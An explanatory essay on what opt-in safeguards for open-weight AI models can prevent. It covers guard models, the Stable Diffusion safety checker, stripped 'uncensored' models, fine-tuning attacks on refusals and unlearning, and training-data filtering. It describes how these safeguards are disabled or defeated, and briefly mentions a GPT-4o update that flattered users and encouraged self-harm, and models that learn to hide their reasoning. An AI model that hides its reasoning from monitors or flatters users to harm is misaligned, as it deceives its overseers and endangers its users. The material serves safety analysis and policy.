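# What opt-in safeguards for open-weight AI models can and cannot protect against

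## Open weights, deployers and where safeguards run

An open-weight AI model, such as Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss, is one whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and change. The organisations that release these models often publish safety tools with them, such as filters that check what users type and what the model answers, written content rules, and code that puts a hidden mark on generated images. These tools are opt-in, meaning they work only if whoever runs the model installs them and leaves them on. They may be very useful to a company that wants to protect its customers, but someone who downloads the same model to do harm can ignore them. The dangers these tools can reduce therefore depend on where each safeguard runs in an AI product and who controls that part of the product.

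### What a download hands over

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a much shorter program that does arithmetic with them. The program takes in text encoded as numbers, processes it layer by layer using the weights, and predicts the next fragment of text. During training, the developer (the organisation that trains and releases the model) repeatedly adjusts the weights against examples until the predictions are good. The weights almost entirely determine what the model can do and how it tends to respond.

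Open weights are not hard to copy. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion parameters and takes up about 61 gibibytes, small enough to fit on a single data-centre graphics processor. The smaller one runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

The weights of a closed model stay on machines that the developer controls. Users send requests over the internet, through a chat app or an API (an interface that lets other companies' software send requests). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access that runs from models no outsider can use, through chat apps and APIs, to downloadable weights, and then to the release of weights, training code and data together. Strictly, only the full release is "open source". Most models that people call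 open source are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the weights but not the training code or data, and sometimes, as with Llama, attaches a licence with restrictions.

A weight holder, meaning anyone with a copy of the weights and the hardware to run them, can do much that an API customer cannot. A hospital can use the model while keeping patient records on its own computers. A small firm can fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) to work in a minority language or draft legal documents. Researchers can examine its internals for flaws.

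In exchange, the developer gives up controls it has over a closed model, such as logging requests and searching the logs for misuse, asking customers who they are, banning accounts, repairing a fault for everybody at once, and withdrawing the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that once the weights are out, it can neither revoke an attacker's access nor add new protections.

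A little control remains after a model's weights are released. Hugging Face or the code-sharing site GitHub can take the model down. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a real barrier to casual wrongdoers, though it doesn't affect copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

### One request, from user to answer

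Suppose a company runs an app for practising foreign languages on an open-weight model. The company is the deployer, a term for anyone who runs a model, whether for themselves or to offer a service to others. A user sends a message in the app.

In a carefully built app, the message goes first to an input filter. This is often a guard model, a separate model that classifies prompts or answers as allowed or not. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* is one example. In Meta's sample code, it is given a question about how to make a bomb and outputs only the word "unsafe" and the code S9, which stands for indiscriminate weapons. The label stops nothing unless the app's own code acts on it, for example by sending back a stock refusal or a helpline number, or by alerting a member of staff.

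If the message passes, the app's code adds it to the company's standing instructions and sends both to the main model, which computes a reply. The main model has its own protections. OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of gpt-oss's training data, and later trained the model to refuse many kinds of request. The effects of both measures are in the weights, so they come with every copy, and the company running the app did not have to install anything to get them.

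The reply then goes through an output filter, which may be the same guard model, before the user sees it. Deployers can use either filter or both. An input filter catches a dangerous request before the main model responds. An output filter lets the model try to answer a risky question well. For example, a despairing user who mentions suicide might get a kind and sensible reply, where an input filter would have cut the conversation off. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering lowered the rate of safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the rate of refusals more.

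Some models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and deployers can check this text as well as the answer. OpenAI chose not to train gpt-oss to keep its chain of thought presentable, because such training can teach a model to hide its reasoning while still misbehaving, and OpenAI wanted deployers to be able to monitor that reasoning. The chain of thought can therefore contain false statements and language that breaks OpenAI's content rules, so OpenAI tells deployers to filter, moderate or summarise it before showing it to users.

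A model-level safeguard is protection that the developer has trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests. A system-level safeguard is protection in the software around the model, such as an input or output filter. "System" here means the whole product, including the model. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* for deployers uses the same two terms. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* makes much the same distinction between "model-based" and "scaffolding-based" safeguards, and says that anyone can trivially disable the scaffolding.

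An opt-in safeguard is a system-level safeguard that comes with an open-weight model and works only if the deployer chooses to run it. The technique can be the same one a closed-model company uses. ChatGPT also has filters, but OpenAI runs them, and users can't turn them off.

### The tools on offer

Guard models are the most common kind. Meta trained Llama Guard 4 to sort text and images into fourteen fixed hazard categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation and election misinformation. Google's equivalent is ShieldGemma. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* lists text classifiers in three sizes, which check prompts and answers against set policies, and a newer image classifier. Meta's more specialised *Llama Prompt Guard 2* checks only for attacks on the model itself, namely jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round its refusals) and instructions planted in the text it processes.

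OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy written by the deployer rather than a built-in list of hazards. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes the policy and a piece of content, then outputs a verdict with its reasoning. A video-game forum could ban talk of cheating, and an app with teenage users could set stricter rules on sexual content. Deployers can change the rules by editing the policy, whereas an ordinary classifier would need retraining. OpenAI adds that deployers decide "how, if at all," to use the verdicts.

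The written policy therefore becomes a safety tool that a developer or a charity can draft and give away. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with the online-safety organisation ROOST, recommends that a policy have four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what breaks the rule and what doesn't, and short borderline examples. Early testing suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly a page of text. The guide's sample spam policy grades messages from a harmless "Please respond ASAP" up to requests for passwords, which it marks for escalation.

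Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, publishes filters for sexual and copyright-infringing content alongside the weights of *FLUX.2 [dev]*, for use on both prompts and finished images. The accompanying code also includes an example of watermarking, which alters pixels slightly so that software can later recognise the image as AI-made, but doesn't prevent anyone from generating it.

### The parties, and two questions about them

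The language app involved a developer, a deployer and a user. Often there is also a host, a deployer that runs open-weight models on its own machines and sells access to them. Many companies rent access from a host because running a large model takes expensive hardware. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) also lists model adapters, who fine-tune a model and pass it on, and argues that all these actors should share responsibility for reducing risk because none of them controls the whole chain. There are also third-party victims, who may never have used the system, such as a woman whose face appears in a fake nude or a pensioner who gets a fraudulent message. Users can be victims too, as when a chatbot encourages someone to hurt himself.

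OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank instructions so that hosts and the app companies that rent from them could each set rules. The host's system message is meant to outrank the app company's message, which outranks the user's. This safeguard depends on both the deployer, who writes the rules, and the weights, which determine how reliably the model follows them. gpt-oss follows them less reliably than OpenAI's closed models do. On a test of resisting users' attempts to extract a system message, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.83 and the closed o4-mini scored 0.99. OpenAI warns that deployers may therefore be less able to stop jailbreaks this way than OpenAI is with its closed model.

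One person can also fill several of these roles. Someone who runs gpt-oss-20b on a home computer is both deployer and user, and can keep or delete every filter. For any given harm, it helps to ask who controls the weights and who intends the harm.

A fraudster who uses the language app to write scam messages intends harm but does not control the weights, and he can reach the model only through the company's filters. The app could also give a distressed user dangerous advice without anyone intending harm. The outcome then depends on whether the company is a willing deployer, which wants to prevent harm and runs the safeguards, or a careless deployer, which means no harm but leaves them off. If the fraudster downloads the model and runs it himself, he becomes a malicious weight holder, who both intends harm and decides whether any filter runs.

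### What developers tell deployers to add

In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI writes that in some contexts companies building on the models "will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the system-level protections around its own API and products. OpenAI usually publishes a "system card" with a new model, but it called this one a model card because other people would build the systems and decide how to keep them safe.

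Matching OpenAI's protections takes a lot of work. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, which a slower reasoning model then checks against detailed policies. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power. gpt-oss-safeguard gives deployers an open version of the slower model, but they have to provide everything else, including the computers.

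Meta says much the same in *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), the model card for one of its Llama 4 models. It writes that large language models "are not designed to be deployed in isolation" and belong in a larger system with guardrails "as required". Meta describes its own task as aligning the model against a standard set of risks, after which the companies building on Llama define their own policies. It says these companies "should deploy" Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield, which screens generated code.

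The importance of that "should" depends partly on which code a deployer starts with. Meta's demonstration apps include the safeguards by default, so a company that builds on one of them has filters unless it removes them. But the few lines of sample code in the same model card load Llama 4 and generate text with no filter. The licence supplies the model "as is" and makes the licensee solely responsible for judging whether a use is appropriate.

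Black Forest Labs goes further and makes protection a condition of use. Under the non-commercial licence for FLUX.2 [dev], deployers must run filters or review images by hand. The company may approach deployers at random to verify that they do, but only those it knows about. It can ban customers who repeatedly break the rules on its own API. If someone misuses a downloaded copy, it can send takedown requests to the websites and businesses involved, provided it finds out about them.

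One of the three aims stated in Meta's card is to protect the companies that build on Llama "against adversarial users", which suggests these protections are meant to stop people who attack an app by typing into it. OpenAI treats the attacker who holds the weights as a separate problem. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, it fine-tuned a copy as such an attacker might, to see how dangerous the model could become in biology and cybersecurity, and based its decision to release the model partly on the result.

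## Why an opt-in safeguard binds only those who choose it

A company that wants to protect its customers has good reason to run an opt-in filter, but the filter won't stop a malicious person who has the model's weights, because that person has no reason to turn it on.

1. A separate safeguard acts only if the party running the model runs the safeguard too.
2. The weight holder decides what runs.
3. Someone who intends the harm gains by leaving the safeguard out, and pays almost nothing to do so.
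4. Someone who wants to avoid the harm gains by running it.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 support the conclusion that willing deployers will run opt-in safeguards, which will reduce harm if the safeguards work tolerably well. With premise 3 in place of premise 4, the conclusion is that malicious weight holders will leave the safeguards out, so the safeguards will not reduce the harm these people do.

An opt-in filter cannot stop someone who leaves it out, however good the filter is. A perfect filter is as easy to leave out as a poor one, and a fraudster gains more by leaving out the perfect one because it would have stopped him every time.

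The premises also don't account for the careless deployer, who gains nothing from the harm but isn't trying to prevent it. What he does depends on habit, cost and the software's default settings.

### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

The clearest early case is Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions, whose weights Stability AI released in August 2022. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* reports that the model uses 6.9 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers could supply. It also announces a "Safety Classifier included by default in the overall software package".

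Stability AI did not document how this classifier, usually called the safety checker, worked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked it out from the code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. Once the model has made an image, the checker passes it to CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and text into vectors (long lists of numbers) so that a picture and a fitting caption end up close together. The checker then compares the image's vector with 17 stored vectors, each standing for a forbidden concept. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The checker blacks out the image if cos(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ for any of the 17 concepts, where v is the image's vector, cᵢ is the concept's vector and tᵢ is that concept's own threshold. Three more vectors stand for depictions of children. If an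 image is close to one of those, the checker becomes stricter by lowering all 17 thresholds.

The code contained the vectors but not the words they represented. Rando and colleagues recovered the words and found that all 17 concepts concerned sex or nudity. Violence and gore were not on the list. The version that Stability AI first gave to researchers lacked the checker until three days before the public release.

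The checker ran only after the model had generated an image, so it did not change what the weights could produce. It was a short piece of code on the user's own computer. In the week of Stable Diffusion's release, Andy Baio noted in *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art* (2022) that the checker was on by default but "easily disabled". Two days after the release, Reddit banned three forums for sexual images made with the model. Baio presumed the cause was a rush of fake celebrity nudes.

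Diffusers, a popular software library for running image models, later gained a simpler way to switch the checker off. Someone announced the change in *Lesson 9 official topic*, a forum thread for an online machine-learning course, and asked readers to turn the checker off only for experiments and research, never in "anything facing the public". It is sensible to treat a student alone with a model differently from a company serving strangers, but the request could only work on readers who wanted to respect it.

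Stability AI wrote that the checker would remove images "that may not be desired by the model user" and that users could readily adjust its settings. On that description, the checker was a convenience that users could decline, not a barrier to abuse. Stability AI left responsible use to the licence, which it described as making ethical and legal use "your responsibility".

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, conclude that Stable Diffusion's licence, user agreement, beta testing and checker together formed no substantial barrier to misuse. They compare it with DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI had released four months earlier and kept on its own machines. OpenAI filtered both prompts and finished images, required users to register with a verified email address, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers got some sexual images past these controls, but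 Kamachee and colleagues know of no case in which anyone used DALL-E 2 successfully and at scale to make fake nudes of particular people. Versions of Stable Diffusion became standard tools for making them.

The comparison fits the argument, but the difference in outcome reflects what each model had learned and how far outsiders could change it, as well as who ran the filter. OpenAI had filtered sexual images out of DALL-E 2's training data, while Stability AI trained the first Stable Diffusion models on web data that included a substantial amount of pornography. Hobbyists could also fine-tune Stable Diffusion to depict a given person from three to five photographs, which DALL-E 2's users could not do.

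### From one image filter to a general rule

By 2025 the point about the safety checker was being made about open-weight models in general. The UK AI Security Institute considers external safeguards trivial to disable, but says they can protect against accidental harm and "harmful use by unsophisticated actors", and that companies building on a model can include them in their products.

The first two uses follow from the positive conclusion, but the last does not follow from the argument, because an unsophisticated actor who intends harm would still gain by leaving the filter out. The institute must be assuming that some such people won't manage to leave it out, or won't try. That is plausible, but the institute offers it as a judgement, without measurements.

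Casper and colleagues use the same observation to set the scope of their survey of open research problems. They cover only safeguards with "distinct implications" for open-weight models. A safeguard qualifies only if it is applicable to open-weight releases and is not trivial to disable. Filters for harmful outputs do not qualify because closed models also use them and anyone with the weights can turn them off. The survey therefore leaves out content moderation tools and covers topics such as the choice of training data, tamper-resistant training, and staged release.

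Despite this rule, Casper and colleagues write that filters "can be very valuable to release alongside open-weight models". They use the rule to identify research problems specific to open weights. Whether it should guide policy depends on the policy. A government deciding whether a model is safe to release despite its knowledge of pathogens would do well to ignore any safeguard that an attacker can trivially disable. The same rule would be a mistake in a law on chatbot companies, because the party that has to run the filter is an identifiable, regulated business.

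The word "trivially" also matters because Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. Filters and protections in the weights can therefore both be removed, but they differ in how much work that takes. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how to make removal harder. They focus on the weights because users' full access to a model's parameters makes external guardrails "extremely difficult to enforce".

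### Who decides what runs

Premise 1, that a separate safeguard acts only if the party running the model runs it too, is nearly true by definition. But other people can run the same tool elsewhere. A social network could use gpt-oss-safeguard to check every post, including those that a fraudster wrote at home with an unfiltered model, and the fraudster couldn't switch that filter off. The network can only catch what reaches it, though, so it might catch a scam advert but not toxin-making instructions that someone keeps on their own laptop.

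Under Premise 2, the weight holder decides what runs. Many users of open-weight models never hold the weights and instead rent access from a host, so the host decides what runs for them.

Replicate runs image models for paying customers, including Stability AI's later model SDXL and Black Forest Labs' Flux. According to its *Safety checking*, the company turns on the safety checker on its website for both base models and every fine-tuned version of them, but customers who send requests through the API may turn it off. Replicate explains that the checker sometimes flags harmless images, and that customers may prefer to use their own checker or another company's.

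Two people can therefore use the same weights on the same company's machines but have different control over the filter. For the website user, premise 2 fails and the safeguard is not optional. The host lets the API customer decide whether to use the filter, a choice customers otherwise lose by renting, but the host can still refuse to serve anyone who breaks its terms of service.

How many people can run a model themselves, rather than through a host, depends largely on hardware. In 2022 anyone with a good gaming computer could run Stable Diffusion with or without its safety checker. When a language model needs a data-centre processor, most individuals have to rent access, and the host's filter can stop them until they find a more permissive host or can afford their own machine.

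Safeguards on closed models also depend on the developer's choices. xAI has not released the weights of Grok Imagine, its image and video model, so it alone chooses the filters. In late December 2025, users of Grok's image-editing feature began making sexualised pictures of people without their consent. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of 7,751 such images in an hour at the peak. xAI could have blocked those images because it controlled the weights, but its safeguards at the time were inadequate.

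### When people leave the default alone

According to Premise 3, someone who intends harm gains by leaving the safeguard out and loses almost nothing. Leaving it out takes little effort for anyone who can edit a line of code or follow a tutorial. But Bengio and colleagues observe that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and they reserve their concern for highly motivated malicious actors. A person who intends harm has the incentive by definition, so whether he succeeds depends on his skill and persistence.

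A default safety filter is weaker than it looks against the people it is meant to stop, because defaults last when nobody notices them and these people are the most likely to notice the filter. Someone who uses Stable Diffusion to paint landscapes may never learn that it has a safety checker, but a user who tries to make a fake nude gets a black square at the first attempt and has a reason to look up the setting.

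Not every user needs the skill to remove a filter, because one person can remove it and share the result with thousands. Kamachee and colleagues recount that soon after Stable Diffusion's release, enthusiasts were publishing versions fine-tuned on sexual images, with simple interfaces and ready-made settings. Dozens of "nudifier" apps followed, which let people with no technical knowledge make a fake nude in minutes without disabling anything themselves.

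Even so, Kamachee and colleagues argue that small obstacles reduce harm even when determined people can get round them. Their main evidence comes from online piracy. One study they cite found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, although anyone willing to look harder could still find pirated copies.

The parallel with piracy is limited, because a pirate who gives up can buy the film, but there is no lawful version of a fake nude of a classmate. Kamachee and colleagues also have in mind obstacles that users don't control, such as what a developer leaves out of the training data or which models a website agrees to host. They set external filters aside because users can trivially disable them. The evidence does suggest that some people who would do harm on a whim will drop the idea if it takes effort, and Kamachee and colleagues note that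 many who make these images are unskilled minors. A filter that is on by default in an easy-to-use app may deter some of them, at least until they hear of an app without one.

### What a filter costs someone who means well

Premise 4, that someone who wants to avoid the harm gains by running the safeguard, is true only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Filters use computing time, and somebody has to install them and act on what they flag. They also block innocent requests. When Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, its safety checker blocked 8 of 15 images, none of which was explicit. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, "a man" or "a woman". A company whose customers make political cartoons might reasonably conclude that the checker was broken and turn it off.

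The deployer pays these costs, but much of the benefit goes to other people. If a language app's filter stops a fraudster from writing convincing messages, it protects the pensioners he would have cheated, who aren't the company's customers and will never know. A company can want to protect them and still spend the money on something else.

A deployer who willingly runs a safeguard may still be wrong about what it does. Suppose a developer in 2022 built an image-generation app for children on Stable Diffusion and left the safety checker on. The checker would not have blocked violent images, and he would have had no documentation of that gap. Rando and colleagues argue that the missing documentation kept app developers from assessing the risk and adding stronger filters where needed. The people responsible for the checker told the researchers that they had hidden the list of blocked concepts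 to spare users the explicit words, but this also hid it from the developers most likely to act on it.

A developer can also become a careless deployer without meaning to. They may plan to add a filter before launch, run out of time, and still not have one a year later, when the app has a hundred thousand users.

### Leaving a filter out and defeating one

A fraudster who uses someone else's app has to defeat its filter. If he runs the model himself, he can leave the filter out, which achieves the same result with far less effort.

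Defeating a safeguard takes repeated attempts. In the second update to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers in tests got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time (1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.067). Real attackers learn from their failures, so later attempts are probably better than early ones. Bengio's figure appears in a discussion of models trained to resist attack, so it is only a rough guide to filters.

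Defences of this kind have been improving. Computer Weekly reports that the time the AI Security Institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way past a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. But according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the institute tested still had some way round its protections.

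A safeguard that takes an expert several hours to defeat deters amateurs. The operator can also log an attacker's attempts, close his account and repair the weakness he found. None of this applies to someone who runs the model on his own machine and leaves out the filter, because he has no safeguard to defeat and no operator can see or stop him. A guard model that takes days to defeat instead of hours will therefore better protect hosts and app companies without affecting him.

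Publishing a guard model may also help those who want to defeat it. Bengio and colleagues warn that malicious actors can study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed ones. By the same reasoning, an attacker could download the guard model that an app company uses and practise against it without the company logging the attempts. Rando and colleagues, however, favour openness and argue that a safeguard should not depend on secrecy. Their own work supports this, since they recovered the checker's hidden list by trying likely words until the vectors matched. Keeping the list secret had failed to protect it and had kept honest developers from knowing what was on it. But an attacker who can practise in private still has an advantage over one who can't, so a company that uses a published filter would be wise to add checks of its own.

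### Putting numbers on the argument

How much good an opt-in safeguard does depends on who causes the harm and on what those people do when something blocks them. A simple formula combines these factors:

share of harm prevented = Σ over actor classes of (share of harm × adoption × effectiveness × (1 − displacement))

An actor class is a group such as willing deployers or malicious weight holders. Its share of harm is the part of total harm that would occur through that group if nobody ran safeguards. Adoption is the fraction of the group that runs the safeguard, and effectiveness is the fraction of harmful cases that the safeguard stops when it is running. Displacement in the formula is the fraction of blocked harm that happens anyway because blocked users move to another service or to their own copy of the model.

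The table applies the formula to two kinds of harm, using invented figures to show how the formula behaves. The first is harm to users of consumer apps, such as dangerous advice to someone in distress. The example assumes these users weren't looking for the harmful answer, so they won't search for it elsewhere if they don't get it. The second is the deliberate development of weapons, where a blocked user will usually try another route.

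| Harm and actor class | Share of harm | Adoption | Effectiveness | 1 − displacement | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App users: willing deployers | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.315 |
| App users: careless deployers | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.063 |
| App users: malicious weight holders | 0.05 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| **App users: total** | | | | | **about 38%** |
| Weapons: misuse of honest services | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.009 |
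| Weapons: malicious weight holders | 0.9 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| **Weapons: total** | | | | | **about 1%** |

In the app case, most of the remaining harm comes through careless deployers, four-fifths of whom run no filter. If their adoption rose from 0.2 to 0.8, perhaps because hosts turned filters on by default, the share of harm prevented would rise from about 38% to about 57%. If researchers instead raised the filter's effectiveness from 0.7 to 0.95 for everyone who uses it, the share would reach only about 51%. Even a fully effective filter would prevent no more than 54%, because the rest of the harm comes through deployers who don't run it.

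With these figures, ten percentage points of extra effectiveness prevent 5.4% of the harm, compared with about 3.2% for ten points of extra adoption among careless deployers. Raising adoption can prevent more harm here because adoption starts so low and has much further to rise, so it won't always matter more than quality. The two also multiply each other, so making both improvements at once would bring the total harm prevented to about 77%, a gain larger than the sum of the separate gains.

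Neither improvement does much in the weapons case. Raising effectiveness from 0.5 to 0.95 would increase the share of harm prevented from 0.9% to 1.7%. Even if every honest service ran a perfect filter and no blocked user found another route, the filters would prevent only 10% of the harm, because malicious weight holders account for the other 90% and run no filter.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that most would-be weapon makers hold the weights. If the model were so large that few of them could run it, and it had few rivals of similar ability, honest services might account for 0.6 of the harm, and displacement might fall from 0.8 to 0.2. With adoption still at 0.9 and effectiveness at 0.5, filters would prevent about 22% of the harm. The same filters would prevent over twenty times as much harm as before, only because their targets had to use somebody else's machine.

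The formula's simplifications could make the totals too high or too low. It treats adoption and effectiveness as independent, although a company that installs a filter probably also takes more care to set it up well. It also sets adoption among malicious weight holders to zero, which ignores the few who never change the defaults. In the app case, if a tenth of them left the filter on, the total would rise by only about a third of a percentage point. The effect would be larger for harms caused mostly by unskilled people acting on impulse.

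The totals are also shares of each kind of harm, so they can't be compared as amounts. One percent of the expected harm from a weapon that could kill thousands of people may exceed 38% of the harm from bad advice in apps. A host could therefore have good reason to filter questions about pathogens even if nine out of ten of the people it worries about never use its service.

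## Whether safeguards inside the weights hold any better

A malicious weight holder can remove refusals trained into a model, just as they can run the model without a separate filter. Training protection into the weights therefore seems no better than a filter at stopping them.

Since enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, Casper and colleagues conclude that protection against tampering can at most make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". A safeguard's value therefore depends on how hard it is for someone with the weights to get past it.

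| Safeguard | What a weight holder must do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filter | Leave it out | None |
| Trained refusals | Remove them, or download a copy without them | Modest skill and computing time, or just a download |
| Training meant to resist tampering | Fine-tune the model for somewhat longer | More computing time |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of the training data | Teach the model what it never learned | Finding or writing expert material |

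### Refusals and stripped copies

Safety training changes how a model responds much more than it changes the model's knowledge. A 2023 study by Jain and colleagues described the effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that the model keeps. A year later, Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused. When they removed that part, models refused far less often.

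In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write that removing a model's safeguards takes little expertise or money. They report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed appeared after its release.

Most people who want a model with its safeguards removed can download one instead of making it themselves. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which indicate that someone has removed the safeguards. The figure doesn't show how many people use these models, or for what.

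New models lose their refusals quickly. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, promised the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November 2026. By 11 November, Stokel-Walker had found an "unrestricted" version on Hugging Face. Removal isn't always complete, though. That version's uploader claims that another of its models with refusals stripped out still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

A malicious weight holder may only have to download a different copy of the model to avoid its refusals, which is little harder than leaving out a filter. Refusals make more difference for a careless deployer, because the official version includes them but doesn't include a filter.

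### The case for publishing stripped models

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann develops Heretic, a tool that removes refusals from mainstream models. He calls safety training "censorship" and says that removing it "turns a model into an answering machine". He also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language account of Stokel-Walker's article.

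The argument has some force, because a model that refuses to write attack code is of little use to someone testing whether her own server is vulnerable. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, calls stripped models "a natural magnet for the bad guys", but he accepts that they help security professionals investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits make up for the risks, because nobody controls a model once it has been released. Arditi would like people to be able to customise a model without removing nearly all its safeguards.

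Weidmann may well be right about most of the demand, but the harm depends on the remaining users, who can download the models as easily as researchers can. Woodward says that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering stripped models to everyone on a popular website.

Hugging Face's rules ban models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals doesn't necessarily break those rules, since its maker may not have designed it for those purposes. In early October 2026 the site took down a model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use, but left up others by the same uploader. Hugging Face did not explain the difference to Stokel-Walker. If it took the model down because of the name, the uploader could have avoided the removal by choosing a different one.

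### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make the safeguards in the weights harder to remove. One family of methods, called unlearning, tries to suppress dangerous knowledge a model has already acquired. Bengio reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse such methods.

Another method, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal processing when a harmful subject comes up. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that this worked well against hostile prompts, but that fine-tuning the model on ordinary Wikipedia text soon disabled it. A company could therefore remove this protection by accident while adapting a model to its own business.

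O'Brien and colleagues left a third method, TAR, out of their comparison because it was expensive and hard to run reliably. In earlier tests, it had withstood fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks. They write that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer are generally enough to undo existing techniques, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge these criticisms but think it is far too early to give up on the approach.

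### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning dangerous material. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text, and filtered biological material out of the data for some of them. As a stand-in for real weapons knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a test that covers related but harmless material in subjects such as virology.

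The filter worked in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and were kept without further checks. A small classifier then read the rest and judged whether each one dealt with the unwanted subject. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training set's documents.

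Multiple-choice scores can be misleading. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model had to assess each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

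The researchers then attacked their own models, fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best earlier safeguards. Training on Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge.

The filtering had no visible effect on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. But it removed a lot of harmless text, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that this could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. They also tried adding documents with deliberately false biology to make the models even harder to retrain. This didn't help, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

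### When the prompt supplies what is missing

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering even with the abstract, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with a supplied abstract defeated every defence.

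It is hard to say how serious this weakness is. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool probably gives limited uplift (improvement in someone's ability to cause harm), because the person could have searched without it. That seems too quick, because someone could find a technical paper and not understand it. But the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the result shows that a filtered model can read a passage about biology, not that it could guide a beginner through a project whose details are spread across dozens of papers.

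This weakness can also be useful, because a virology laboratory could give a filtered model the relevant papers and recover some of the help that filtering removed.

### What it would cost to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. The researchers' attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for each processor.

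Good data would probably cost far more. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues infer that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help. Dangerous material might be harder to assemble than the harmless substitute they used, though they say nobody yet understands how the effort put into such a dataset relates to its effect on a model.

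If expert data is the main obstacle, filtering is most useful against people who lack expertise, who are also the people a knowledgeable model would help most. A specialist who could write the missing training material probably needs the model much less. A government weapons programme could afford to hire the specialist and acquire the data.

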